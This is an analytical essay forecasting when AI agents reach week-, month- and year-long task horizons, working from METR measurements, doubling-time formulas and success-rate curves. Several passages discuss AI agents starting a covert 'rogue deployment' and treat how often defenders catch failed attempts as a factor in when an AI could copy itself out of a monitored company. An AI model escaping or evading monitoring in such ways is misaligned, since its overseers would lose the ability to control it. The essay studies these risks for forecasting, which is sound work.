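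Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in measured horizons. Today's best agents are also far beyond the flat stretch, so the finding does not directly change a starting figure of 40 hours, but it does make that figure harder to interpret. The data include few long tasks, and most of their times are guesses, so they reveal little about the shape of *f* at 40 hours or at a work month. The next few doublings could come very quickly if *f* has another flat stretch in that range, whereas the same improvement in ability would produce fewer doublings if *f* is steep there.

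### Thin samples and training for the test

A model's horizon estimate depends most on the tasks near that horizon, which are only a small part of the suite's 170 or 228 tasks. When METR put Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a complaint that the test covered only 14 samples. The whole suite had 170 tasks at the time, so the figure of 14 makes sense only as a count of tasks within a narrow range of lengths. If 14 tasks near the horizon alone determined the estimate, with a slope of 1, going from 7 successes to 9 would multiply an agent's horizon by 1.8, which equals three months of progress at the current rate.

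A developer could obtain two extra successes by training on similar work, a worry raised in *how to game the metr plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Developers have a motive to do this. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's scores, and that some people, exaggerating slightly, credit the chart with holding up the stock market. METR makes it harder to train on the tasks themselves by keeping some private and testing open-source models only through providers that retain no data. But it has published descriptions of the kinds of work the tasks involve, and a company can find or build plenty of similar exercises.

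Even when developers aren't targeting METR's suite, ordinary commercial training probably raises horizons on it faster than on work that calls for judgement. This is because reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success, works best when a computer can check the answer, and METR scores most of its tasks this way. Whether this makes a forecast unreliable depends on the hazard. Practising thousands of hacking exercises makes an agent better at hacking, so much of the gain is real for cyber attacks. The same training would help much less with keeping a fraudulent business going.

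Cheating and tight budgets can distort an estimate as well. METR runs an agent six times on each task, with limits on time and on tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. A run that exhausts its tokens counts as a failure, which lowers the agent's horizon, so METR checks whether the budget was adequate. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag runs for possible cheating, and human reviewers make the final decision. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that decision changed the estimated horizon by about half a doubling.

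The software that connects a model to its tools has a smaller effect. When METR switched from its own system, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the original tasks rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. METR attributed most of the revisions in Time Horizon 1.1 to the new tasks and random variation between runs. On the new suite, three models had almost the same horizons under both systems.

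### Unreleased models

METR's chart covers only public models, and not all of them. In August 2026 it had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. For some hazards, the most important agents are those that companies use internally before release, or never release. Rodriguez reports that METR saw scores for three internal Anthropic models that were better than any public one. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes similar access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. After studying them, METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge.

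METR's 2025 projection for OpenAI allowed for internal models being 60 days ahead of public ones. At the current doubling time, 60 days is a little over half a doubling, so a public horizon of 40 hours would imply an internal one of about 58 hours. The true lead may well be longer, and it varies by company. The internal figure is the right starting point for automated AI research or sabotage inside a developer, while the public figure is the right one for a criminal who rents a public model.

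Including unreleased models can also change the estimated speed of progress. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one can argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and the rate of improvement stayed the same. Adding Anthropic's internal models makes that argument hard to defend and raises the estimated speed-up since October 2025 from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. These figures come from a general capability index, so they don't translate directly into a doubling time for horizons, but they suggest that a slope fitted to public models may lag behind the rate of progress inside the companies.

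### The slope is better known than the level

Suppose the November figure has about the same sampling error as the figure for Opus 4.5 on the January suite, about one doubling either way. Suppose also that the human times could be wrong by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. If the two errors are independent, they combine to about 1.6 doublings, a factor of three. The starting range is then roughly 13 to 120 hours, which moves every forecast date up to six months earlier or later.

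The doubling time is less uncertain. METR tests models on largely the same tasks, so an unusually easy suite would inflate all their time horizons together, and that bias would cancel out of the trend, as would a shared error in the human times. The choice of curve also seems to matter little. In the discussion of *how to game the metr plot*, one reader doubted that the logistic curve was a safe assumption, and another answered that many other curves also fit the data and still give exponential growth. METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days, or about 20% either way, though the estimate also depends on which years one fits.

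This rule fails if the error grows with task length. ErnestScribbler suggested that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, but lacked the data to test this. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, and horizons would be growing faster than measured. Estimated times could have the opposite effect. METR's trend implies 3.3 doublings in a year, but if experts overestimate week-long tasks by a factor of two and get short tasks right, one of those doublings comes from the estimation error, and the true doubling time over that year is about five months instead of 3.6. Because the November suite relies heavily on estimates, this is the most serious doubt about the slope. Timing people on even a few week-long tasks would help a lot to resolve it.

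The starting horizon matters most for nearby thresholds. An error in it shifts every date by the same amount, while the effect of an error in the doubling time grows with each doubling. For a threshold six doublings away, a 20% error in the doubling time shifts the date as much as a factor-of-2.3 error in the starting horizon. Six doublings from a 40-hour work week is 2,560 hours, somewhat more than a work year.

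## Calculating when week-long and month-long tasks are reached

Suppose a model has a time horizon of *H* hours when it comes out, and the frontier horizon doubles every *D* months. After *t* months the frontier horizon is *H* × 2^(*t*/*D*) hours. Setting this equal to the target length and solving for *t* gives the basic formula:

$$\text{months to target} = D \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{target horizon}}{\text{current horizon}}\right)$$

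The logarithm counts the doublings between the two horizons, and the months run from the model's release date.

This example uses the figures that Faisal reports from METR's November update: a 50% horizon of 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of 3.6 months. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) lists GPT-6 Astra among the models released in September 2026, so the count can start in the middle of that month. A work month of 167 hours is 2.06 doublings away, or 7.4 months. A work year of 2,000 hours is 5.64 doublings away, or about 20 months. The table repeats the calculation with a seven-month doubling time, METR's original figure for growth since 2019.

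| Target length | Doublings from 40 hours | At 3.6 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two work weeks (80 hours) | 1 | 3.6 months: January 2027 | 7 months: April 2027 |
| Work month (167 hours) | 2.06 | 7.4 months: April 2027 | 14 months: November 2027 |
| Half a work year (1,000 hours) | 4.64 | 17 months: February 2028 | 33 months: May 2029 |
| Work year (2,000 hours) | 5.64 | 20 months: May 2028 | 40 months: December 2029 |

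These are the dates when a smooth trend line crosses each task length. Horizons actually rise in jumps as new models are released, so the first public model with a work-month horizon could easily come out a month or two before or after April 2027. The right-hand column shows the slow case, in which growth immediately drops back to its long-run rate.

Because the formula uses a logarithm, a large mistake about the length of the hazardous task moves the date by a limited amount. If the task takes ten times as long as the forecaster thought, the date is 3.3 doublings later, which is a year at the current rate and just under two years at the seven-month rate. Kwa and colleagues made a similar point in 2025, writing that even if their own measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead in under a decade to agents that can do a large fraction of the software tasks that take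 people days or weeks.

The formula can also estimate when a warning sign chosen by others will appear. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise governments to choose such signs in advance. One of their examples is AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own, which they say should lead planners to revise any scenario that assumes slow progress. If "several weeks" means 80 to 120 hours of work, the 40-hour example implies that AI will reach a 50% chance of success on such projects between January and March 2027.

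### What a work-year horizon would mean

The dates for the longest tasks are harder to interpret because people rarely do a year of work as one task. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), written by someone who works at METR, makes this point about software. A month-long project divides fairly well once someone has written a design document, and a project that would take one person several years should nearly always be divided. The article suggests that most software projects of many person-months are probably bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. In the extreme case, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on a project of any size, with some agents managing and others carrying out the tasks.

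The author doubits that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who can't see the whole might take two months. The 40-hour example reaches two work months (334 hours) in August 2027, but doesn't reach the full six months until February 2028. In a very large project, planning may therefore be the longest part that can't be split, in which case its length is the one to use in the formula.

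### Published projections

In METR's 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues chose a work month as their target. They noted that new employees typically finish settling in and start to be useful after about a month, so an agent with a one-month horizon might be able to learn the background knowledge a job requires. They also could not rule out that such a system would transform society or be capable of catastrophic harm, even at a 50% success rate. Their main projection was that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month.

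To estimate a range for the date, the paper randomly altered its data 10,000 times for each of several sources of error, refitted the trend each time and recorded when it reached 167 hours. Some of these simulations resampled the tasks, the agents' attempts or the models. Others changed the statistical settings, or multiplied every human completion time by a random factor based on how much real human baselines varied. The central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval of about two years. The paper's discussion gives that interval as mid-2028 to mid-2030, but its introduction extends the range to mid-2031.

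This range is narrow for a forecast four years ahead because hardly any of the simulations produced a doubling time much longer than eight months. Kwa and colleagues warned that most of their uncertainty came from possible changes to the trend and the difference between test tasks and real work, which the simulation left out. They also extrapolated the faster trend from 2024 and 2025 models alone, which brought forward the date for tasks that take a work month to as early as the beginning of 2027. They had little confidence in that date because it rested on seven models.

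OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes, and 167 hours is 6.5 doublings above that. At 207 days per doubling, the basic formula gives a target date of December 2028, about half a year before METR's central estimate from the same data. The dates differ because METR extended a line fitted to all the models, and o3 was above that line. Starting from o3 makes sense if its lead over the trend will last, but not if the lead came from luck or measurement error. It is hard to tell which from a single strong result, and at a seven-month doubling time the choice of starting point can move the date by half a year.

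Malo and colleagues published newer projections in October 2026, in a study of whether companies will build software they now buy. They fitted two straight lines to the logarithm of METR's horizons, one for models released since 2023 and one for models released since 2019. They left out any model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours, following METR's rule. The line for models since 2023 has a doubling time of 129 days (95% interval 102 to 154), or sevenfold growth in a year.

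| Threshold | Trend since 2023 | Trend since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Work week, 50% success | December 2026 | November 2027 |
| Work month, 50% success | September 2027 | November 2028 |
| Work month, 80% success | September 2028 | August 2030 |
| Work year, 80% success | January 2030 | August 2032 |

If the 50% horizon doubles every 129 days, it would reach a work year around the end of 2028, about 15 months after it reaches a work month. The same trend line passes an eight-hour work day in early 2026, roughly when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which has an estimated horizon of 12 hours. That match isn't evidence for the projection, because Opus 4.6 is one of the models used to fit the line.

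Malo and colleagues also resampled the models 10,000 times and took the 5th to 95th percentiles of the resulting dates. For the work month at 50% success on the faster trend, this range runs from April 2027 to February 2028. They note that it reflects only which models are in the sample and ignores uncertainty about METR's choice of tasks. That omission is serious because an unusually easy suite would shift every resample in the same direction. The range also excludes errors in the human times. The factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered would move all the dates by five months in either direction, half the width of the published range.

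The 16-hour rule may also have made the line a little too flat, because the unreliable estimates it excludes are those of the strongest models. It removed the model with the longest estimated horizon, 17.4 hours, which was released in April 2026. Malo and colleagues had no comparable measurements for newer models.

Their work-month date is about five months later than the one in the 40-hour example, mostly because their line doesn't reach 40 hours until December 2026, three months after the release of GPT-6 Astra. The rest of the gap comes from their longer doubling time.

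### How earlier projections turned out

METR's long-run trend was much too slow. Extrapolating from o3 at 207 days per doubling puts the frontier horizon at about 10 hours in September 2026 and at a work week (40 hours) in October 2027. GPT-6 Astra reached 40 hours in September 2026, which was 13 months early and almost four times the projected horizon for that month. The error is larger if one extrapolates from METR's fitted line, which implied a work week in roughly the spring of 2028.

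This comparison mixes different sets of tasks, since METR has changed its suite twice since the projection. The first change made little difference overall. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models for Time Horizon 1.1, the new horizons generally fell within the old confidence intervals. The estimated human times in the November 2026 suite are a bigger worry, but even the low figure of 17 hours, based on ErnestScribbler's factor, is well above 10. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that growth was faster than the 2025 projection, though how much faster is much less clear. The faster version of METR's projection, in which it had little confidence, now looks much closer to the truth.

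Malo and colleagues checked an earlier trend in a similar way. They fitted a line only to frontier models released in 2023 and 2024, then compared it with the eight frontier models measured later. All eight had longer horizons than the line predicted, and the median ratio of actual to predicted horizon was 3.6. That is 1.8 doublings, or almost eight months of growth at the rate they now estimate. The eight results are much closer to one piece of evidence than to eight, because the models took largely the same tests and came out within about a year of one another. Malo and colleagues add that the choice of models and changes in the mix of tasks may have affected the result.

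Their own projection put a work-week horizon in December 2026, but METR's November figures imply that it was reached in September. Errors in the human completion times could alone explain this three-month difference, which is equivalent to a factor of about 1.6 in the horizon.

An experienced forecaster made a similar mistake over a much shorter period. On 14 January 2026, Planned Obsolescence predicted a frontier horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours, the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Planned Obsolescence raised this to 24 because growth might have become faster. GPT-6 Astra reached the 80th percentile with more than three months of the year left.

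The doubling time accounts for most of that error. Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025, 13 months before the end of 2026. A five-hour time horizon that doubles every seven months would reach 18 hours by then. Two weeks after the forecast, METR published an estimated doubling time of 131 days for growth since 2023, which gives about 41 hours. A doubling time of 3.6 months gives 61 hours. The author had seen signs of faster growth but allowed for only a small part of it.

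By February the author already thought the forecast was too low. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, though the results were imperfect and the goals unusually well specified. The author's new guess was a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of 2026 on tasks like METR's. In the 40-hour example, the trend line reaches 78 hours at the end of December and passes 100 in early February 2027, so the new guess looks slightly too high, but the difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the 40-hour figure.

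Other expectations were far too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, driven by much more reinforcement learning and by larger training runs. On METR's tasks, this might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August of that year. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The larger training runs had happened, but without the very large jumps in ability that were expected. Naam describes a more public case. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a fast scenario in which agents would by now complete tasks that take people months, which is at least two doublings beyond a work week.

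The errors therefore depended on the kind of forecast. Forecasts that extended a steady trend from a long history were too low, because growth had sped up and their average still included the slow early years. According to ryan_greenblatt, the doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Faisal reports 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The fast scenarios assumed a larger speed-up than the measurements had shown, and some assumed superexponential growth.

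The past forecasts that were too low do not prove that today's projections are too slow. They all failed because of the same acceleration, which forecasters who now use a doubling time of 3.6 months have already taken into account. If growth returns to an earlier rate, their dates will be too early. Few forecasts have resolved, which Sarma and colleagues count among the field's main weaknesses. As a rough guide to the size of the errors, METR's trend, the line through the 2023 and 2024 models, and the fast scenario for August 2025 were each wrong by close to two doublings, or about seven months of growth at the current rate.

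### Slips in the calculation

Some mistakes in using the formula move the date by as much as a disagreement about AI progress. One is to count from the day a measurement is published instead of the day the model was released. METR added GPT-5.2 to its chart on 4 February 2026, though by Lee's account the model had been out for about two months. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, and METR's update followed on 20 November. Starting the 40-hour example on 20 November gives a work month in early July 2027, more than two months too late. A delay of this length was less than a third of the doubling time when horizons doubled every seven months, but it is now more than half.

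Another mistake is to treat a month as 720 hours, or 30 days of 24 hours. Kwa and colleagues use 167 working hours because people can't work 24 hours a day. With 720 hours, the target is 4.2 doublings away, and the date moves from April to December 2027. Treating a year as 8,760 hours delays the work-year date by almost as much, from May 2028 to January 2029. The confusion is easy to miss for shorter tasks, because a calendar week has 168 hours, almost exactly a work month. Two people who both say that agents will soon manage "week-long" tasks may mean lengths that differ by a factor of four.

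The third mistake is to treat the date for 50% success as the date when agents will do such work reliably. In the projections by Malo and colleagues, raising the success rate to 80% delays the one-work-month horizon by a year on the faster trend and by 21 months on the slower one. The delay is so long because a model's 80% horizon can be much shorter than its 50% horizon. The model with the 17.4-hour horizon at 50% success had a horizon of only 3.1 hours at 80%.

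## Choosing the success rate

Most of the dates so far assume a 50% success rate, and requiring a higher rate can delay them as much as a slower trend would. The Decoder reported that when METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The 50% horizon was 10.7 times as long, a gap of 3.4 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, agents with this gap would reach a given task length at 80% success about a year after reaching it at 50%.

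Opus 4.5 is an extreme case. A reader's comment under the post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* lists the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons for a dozen OpenAI models, and from GPT-4 onward it is always between about 4 and 7. A fivefold gap is 2.3 doublings, or a little over eight months. In the 40-hour example, the work-month date is April 2027. It moves to November 2027 if the doubling time returns to seven months, or to January 2028 if we instead require 80% success and assume a fivefold gap.

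A fixed delay makes sense only if both horizons grow at the same rate. They have so far. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 204 days at 80% success and 207 days at 50%, and METR expects higher success rates to follow a similar trend. But some evidence suggests that horizons at higher success rates may grow more slowly. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 was about the same as those of older models. *Towards a science of AI agent reliability* tested agents on general assistance and simulated customer service, running each task five times with reworded instructions. Over 18 months, the agents' accuracy improved substantially, but their reliability improved only modestly. If the 80% horizon also grows more slowly than the 50% horizon, the delay will increase.

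### A constant chance of failure

To estimate horizons at other success rates, a forecaster needs an assumption about how success declines as tasks get longer. The simplest comes from Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* then declines like a radioactive sample, with the 50% horizon as the half-life:

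$$p = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/T_{50}}, \qquad \frac{T_p}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord's reason is that a long task consists of many steps, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. This would mean agents seldom recover from their mistakes.

Under the formula, the 80% horizon is 0.32 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it. At the current doubling time, the 80% horizon reaches a given length about 6 months after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon reaches it about 22 months after. Ord gave delays of one year and four years because horizons were doubling every seven months when he wrote.

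Ord found that his model fitted the early data about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one parameter instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI system at the time, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. He considered this close enough to the predicted 0.32, given the noise. Later systems fit less well. The ratio is about 0.19 for GPT-5 and 0.09 for Opus 4.5, for which Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes.

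Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the chance of failure rise or fall as a task goes on. Its shape parameter, κ, is 1 when that chance is constant and below 1 when it falls. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, and mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. This result persuaded Ord to give up the constant-rate assumption in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. But the Weibull curve fitted no better overall than METR's, as each was the better fit for seven models. The table shows when agents reach a work month in the 40-hour example under all three assumptions, if every horizon keeps doubling at the same rate.

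| Success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's curve, β = 1 | Weibull curve, κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | April 2027 | April 2027 | April 2027 |
| 80% | October 2027 | December 2027 | February 2028 |
| 90% | February 2028 | April 2028 | September 2028 |
| 99% | February 2029 | April 2029 | May 2030 |

The Weibull curve and METR's curve differ by four months at an 80% success rate and by 15 months at 99%. Ord reports that the fitted Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds its mechanism more plausible, but he mainly concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

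The failure rate may only appear to fall during a task because the data mix easier and harder tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the rest. Its average success rate drops by 28% as task length goes from zero to one hour, but by only 7% from ten hours to eleven, because almost all the tasks it completes at that length are the easier ones. Within each task, the chance of failure per hour stays constant. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that METR's curve can always arise in this way when β is 1 or less. Zhao then compared repeated runs of the same tasks and found no good evidence that any model's failure rate falls within a task. The rate seemed to rise for five leading models in METR's original data, but only under assumptions that can't be checked against the data.

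### Why METR stops at 80%

METR does not report a 99% horizon because its tests could not measure one reliably. In its note on the measure's limits, METR estimates that doing so would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, while the whole January 2026 suite had 228. It would also require that far fewer than 1% of the tasks be faulty. If errors made 2% of them impossible, no agent could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

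Even the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. METR calculates every horizon from the *h* and β of the one curve it fits to a model's results:

$$T_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Failures on very easy tasks can therefore change the estimate for very long ones. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that should have been trivial. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. Removing the failures on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The ratio between the two horizons fell from roughly 11 to between 4 and 5, which cuts the delay between them from a year to about eight months.

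Other reasonable ways of fitting the curve raised recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100% and lowered their 50% horizons by up to 35%. METR predicted held-out tasks best when it gave all models the same slope. That is a good reason not to base a forecast on the unusual gap between the 50% and 80% horizons of one model, such as Opus 4.5. A fivefold gap, with a delay of about eight months, is a safer assumption.

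### How many chances does the agent get?

The right success rate depends mostly on what happens after a failure. If an agent can try as often as it likes and can tell when it has succeeded, a low rate is enough. With a chance *p* per attempt and *k* independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If attempts are independent and each has a 50% chance of success, four attempts give a 94% chance of at least one success. At 10% per attempt, it takes 22 attempts to reach a 90% chance, and at 1% it takes 230. Searching a copy of some software for an exploitable flaw comes close to allowing this kind of repetition, since the search alerts nobody and a working exploit shows that the attempt succeeded. Some AI research is similar, such as making code run faster, where a computer can time every attempt.

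Many hazards allow some failures but not unlimited ones. Suppose that each failed attempt has a chance *d* of exposing the agent, and that exposure ends the campaign. The chance that the agent succeeds before anyone catches it is

$$\frac{p}{p+d(1-p)}.$$

For a 90% chance overall, the agent needs an 8% success rate per attempt if defenders notice one failure in a hundred, 64% if they notice one in five, and 90% if they notice every failure. On METR's curve with β = 1, an agent reaches 90% on a given task two years after it reaches 8%, so monitoring quality can move a hazard's date by about as much as any disagreement over how fast horizons grow. An AI trying to copy itself out of a well-monitored company needs a success rate near the high end of this range. A criminal using an agent to attack many unrelated businesses needs a rate nearer the low end, because a business that catches one intrusion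 may not warn the others.

A high rate is also necessary when nobody can tell that an attempt has failed. An agent that reports a false experimental result may send a research program in the wrong direction for weeks, and running the agent again helps only if someone can recognise the right answer. METR thinks automating some critical, hard-to-check work is worthwhile only at a success rate of 98% or more. Agents don't yet reliably flag their own failures. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* finds that recent models' stated confidence matches their average accuracy better than before, but their ability to predict which tasks they will fail has not improved consistently.

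Estimates of low success rates depend heavily on which curve is used. METR's curve gives an agent with a 40-hour horizon a 19% chance of completing a work-month task, while Ord's constant-rate model gives it less than 6%. The difference matters for the argument that short horizons make rogue replication implausible, because the agent's chance falls below 1% on tasks 6.6 times as long as its horizon under Ord's model, compared with 99 times under METR's curve. The January 2026 suite had no task longer than 30 hours, so its results can't show which curve is right for month-long tasks.

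### Agents tend to fail the same tasks every time

Repeated attempts at a task are far from independent, although the retry formula assumes they are. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome 83% of the time. This would happen about 60% of the time if runs were independent and METR's curve gave the right chance of success for each task.

Retries therefore help less than the formula suggests. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed on another third. If it has an even chance on the rest, one attempt at a task chosen at random succeeds half the time. Five attempts raise this to 66%, compared with 97% if attempts were independent, and no number of attempts can raise it above 67%. An attacker gains more by changing targets than by repeating the same attack, because each new target is a new task that the agent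 may be able to do.

The same pattern makes success more repeatable. Under Ord's model, the horizon for four successes in a row would be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon if all tasks of a given length were equally hard. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which the ordinary horizon was only 2.3 to 2.4 times as long, so the horizon for four in a row reaches a given length about four and a half months later.

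A low 80% horizon partly reflects variation in difficulty among tasks of the same length. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. According to Zhao, the 80% horizon depends on whether it is calculated for a task of typical difficulty or averaged over easy and hard ones. Which version suits a hazard depends on who chooses the task. Someone who can rehearse an attack on a realistic copy of the target can learn whether the agent is able to do it and use the agent only where it succeeds almost every time, so the ordinary 80% horizon understates what the agent can do for them. Someone who has to attempt an unfamiliar task without rehearsing lacks this advantage.

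### Is 50% a low bar?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objects that METR's chart provides little evidence about whether agents are reliable, and he regards unreliability as the main problem with generative AI. He was responding to alarm over Mythos Preview, which had reached the limit of METR's task suite. Marcus points out that it reached the limit only at 50% success, and would be well below it at 80% and further below at 95%. He adds that there are no data at 95% or 99%, so nobody knows whether time horizons at those success rates will keep rising.

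Marcus is right about the missing data, and little evidence supports a forecast that requires 99% success. His objection is weaker at 80%, since METR has measured that horizon for years and it has grown about as fast as the 50% horizon. Using 80% instead of 50% moves the date six months to a year later. Naam makes a stronger version of the argument, based on slow growth in the 80% horizon for OpenAI's own work. For hazards where the agent can easily retry, however, even 50% is higher than it needs, and requiring more reliability would make the forecast date too late.

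The opposite complaint is that METR requires too high a success rate on long tasks, which people often fail too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead measures the task length up to which an AI is more reliable than METR's human testers. The testers' 50% horizon was 98 minutes, compared with 137 for GPT-5, but their success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer, so they overtook GPT-5 at about four and a half hours. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

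The method finds where two curves cross. If an agent's log-odds of success are *a* − *b* log₂ *t*, with *t* in minutes, and people's follow the same formula with their own values, the crossing point *H* is given by

$$\log_2 H = \frac{a_{\text{AI}}-a_{\text{human}}}{b_{\text{AI}}-b_{\text{human}}}.$$

As the two slopes approach each other, the denominator approaches zero and *H* grows without limit. This problem appeared almost at once. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a slope of 0.58, compared with 0.38 for people, and a human-relative horizon of 440 minutes. Opus 4.5 had a slope of 0.40 and a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or 3.7 million work years. The post's author warns against taking that figure literally and recalculated it assuming that people complete 50% of 16-hour tasks, instead of the 22% that METR's data imply. The horizon of Opus 4.5 dropped to 36 minutes, slightly below the recalculated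 horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

This measure can't be used to date anything, because it falls from millions of years to half an hour when the human success rate roughly doubles. The 1.9-month doubling time has the same problem. The human success rates are also weak data, since METR says that its testers had poor incentives to finish long tasks and often failed for irrelevant reasons. Extending the testers' curve to tasks that take a work month gives people a 3% chance of success, but no one has tested that figure.

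Comparing AI reliability with human reliability still makes sense for some thresholds. A company deciding whether to replace its researchers with AI will compare the AI with those researchers, who also make mistakes, so it has no reason to demand a 99% success rate from the AI if it accepts less from them. A useful comparison would need the success rates of people who know the project and have a stake in finishing it. Matching human reliability matters less for an attack, because someone who can make thousands of attempts may do serious damage with an agent that fails far more often than a skilled person would.

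## Choosing the curve: steady growth, trend breaks and accelerating growth

After choosing a success rate, a forecaster has to decide how the horizon will grow. Even steady exponential growth requires choosing a starting year for the trend, because the slope in METR's January 2026 data depends on that year. The doubling time is 196 days since 2019, 131 since 2023 and 89 since 2024. In the 40-hour example, these doubling times put a work-year horizon in September 2029, September 2028 and January 2028, respectively.

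The change of tasks in January explains only part of this pattern, since METR found doubling times of 196, 165 and 109 days for the same windows on the old suite. But a forecaster who combines old-suite results for early models with new-suite results for recent ones may see a bend in the trend that comes partly from the change of tasks.

### Telling a trend break from noise

A trend fitted to a short window reflects how companies train models now, but measurement errors affect its slope much more than they would over a long window. Suppose horizons double every 131 days, and a forecaster compares two models released a year apart. If the first model's horizon is estimated at half its true value and the second's at twice its true value, the estimated doubling time is 76 days. With four years between the models, the same two errors give 111 days.

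Choosing the breakpoint after seeing the data adds a bias. Among many possible starting dates, some will by chance come just before a run of weak results, and a line that starts there will be too steep. A forecaster who tries them all and keeps the steepest will find acceleration even if the growth rate hasn't changed. Adding a break also never worsens the fit, since the forecaster can adjust both its date and the second slope, so a better fit to the same data is weak evidence of a break.

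*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, argues for a break around the start of 2024, with horizons growing about threefold a year before it and tenfold after. Its best supporting evidence is that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. The index and the time horizons are not fully independent, because they cover many of the same models and both reward skill at tasks with checkable answers.

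The 2024 start date is doubtful, however. The post suggests that reinforcement learning may have caused the faster growth, but by Lee's account OpenAI did not release o1, its first reasoning model, until December 2024. ryan_greenblatt also gives a doubling time of 185 days for 2024 alone, which is close to the long-run figure. A trend line that starts in 2024 may be steep mostly because of models released in 2025.

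A commenter on the post pointed out that the 80% horizon had returned to its earlier slope after o3. If only the 50% horizon had sped up, noise in the 50% estimates would be a likely cause. An estimate for a newer model soon weakened this objection. Naam gives an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, about nine times the 27 minutes that METR first reported for Claude Opus 4.5, although that earlier figure comes from the old suite.

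Forecasters can best test a trend break by checking its predictions for models that nobody had measured when they chose it. The rate since 2019 has already failed this test. METR published the two faster rates more than seven months before GPT-6 Astra came out. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours, these rates predict horizons of 25 and 53 hours for September 2026. Both fit Astra's reported 40 hours, given the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, so the result can't show when growth sped up or whether it is still speeding up.

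A one-off jump can also look like a change of slope for several months, but the two lead to different dates for longer tasks. Suppose the doubling time is seven months and a new training method doubles the horizon once. Every later date then comes seven months earlier. If the method instead halves the doubling time, the work-month date in the 40-hour example also comes about seven months earlier, but the work-year date comes 20 months earlier.

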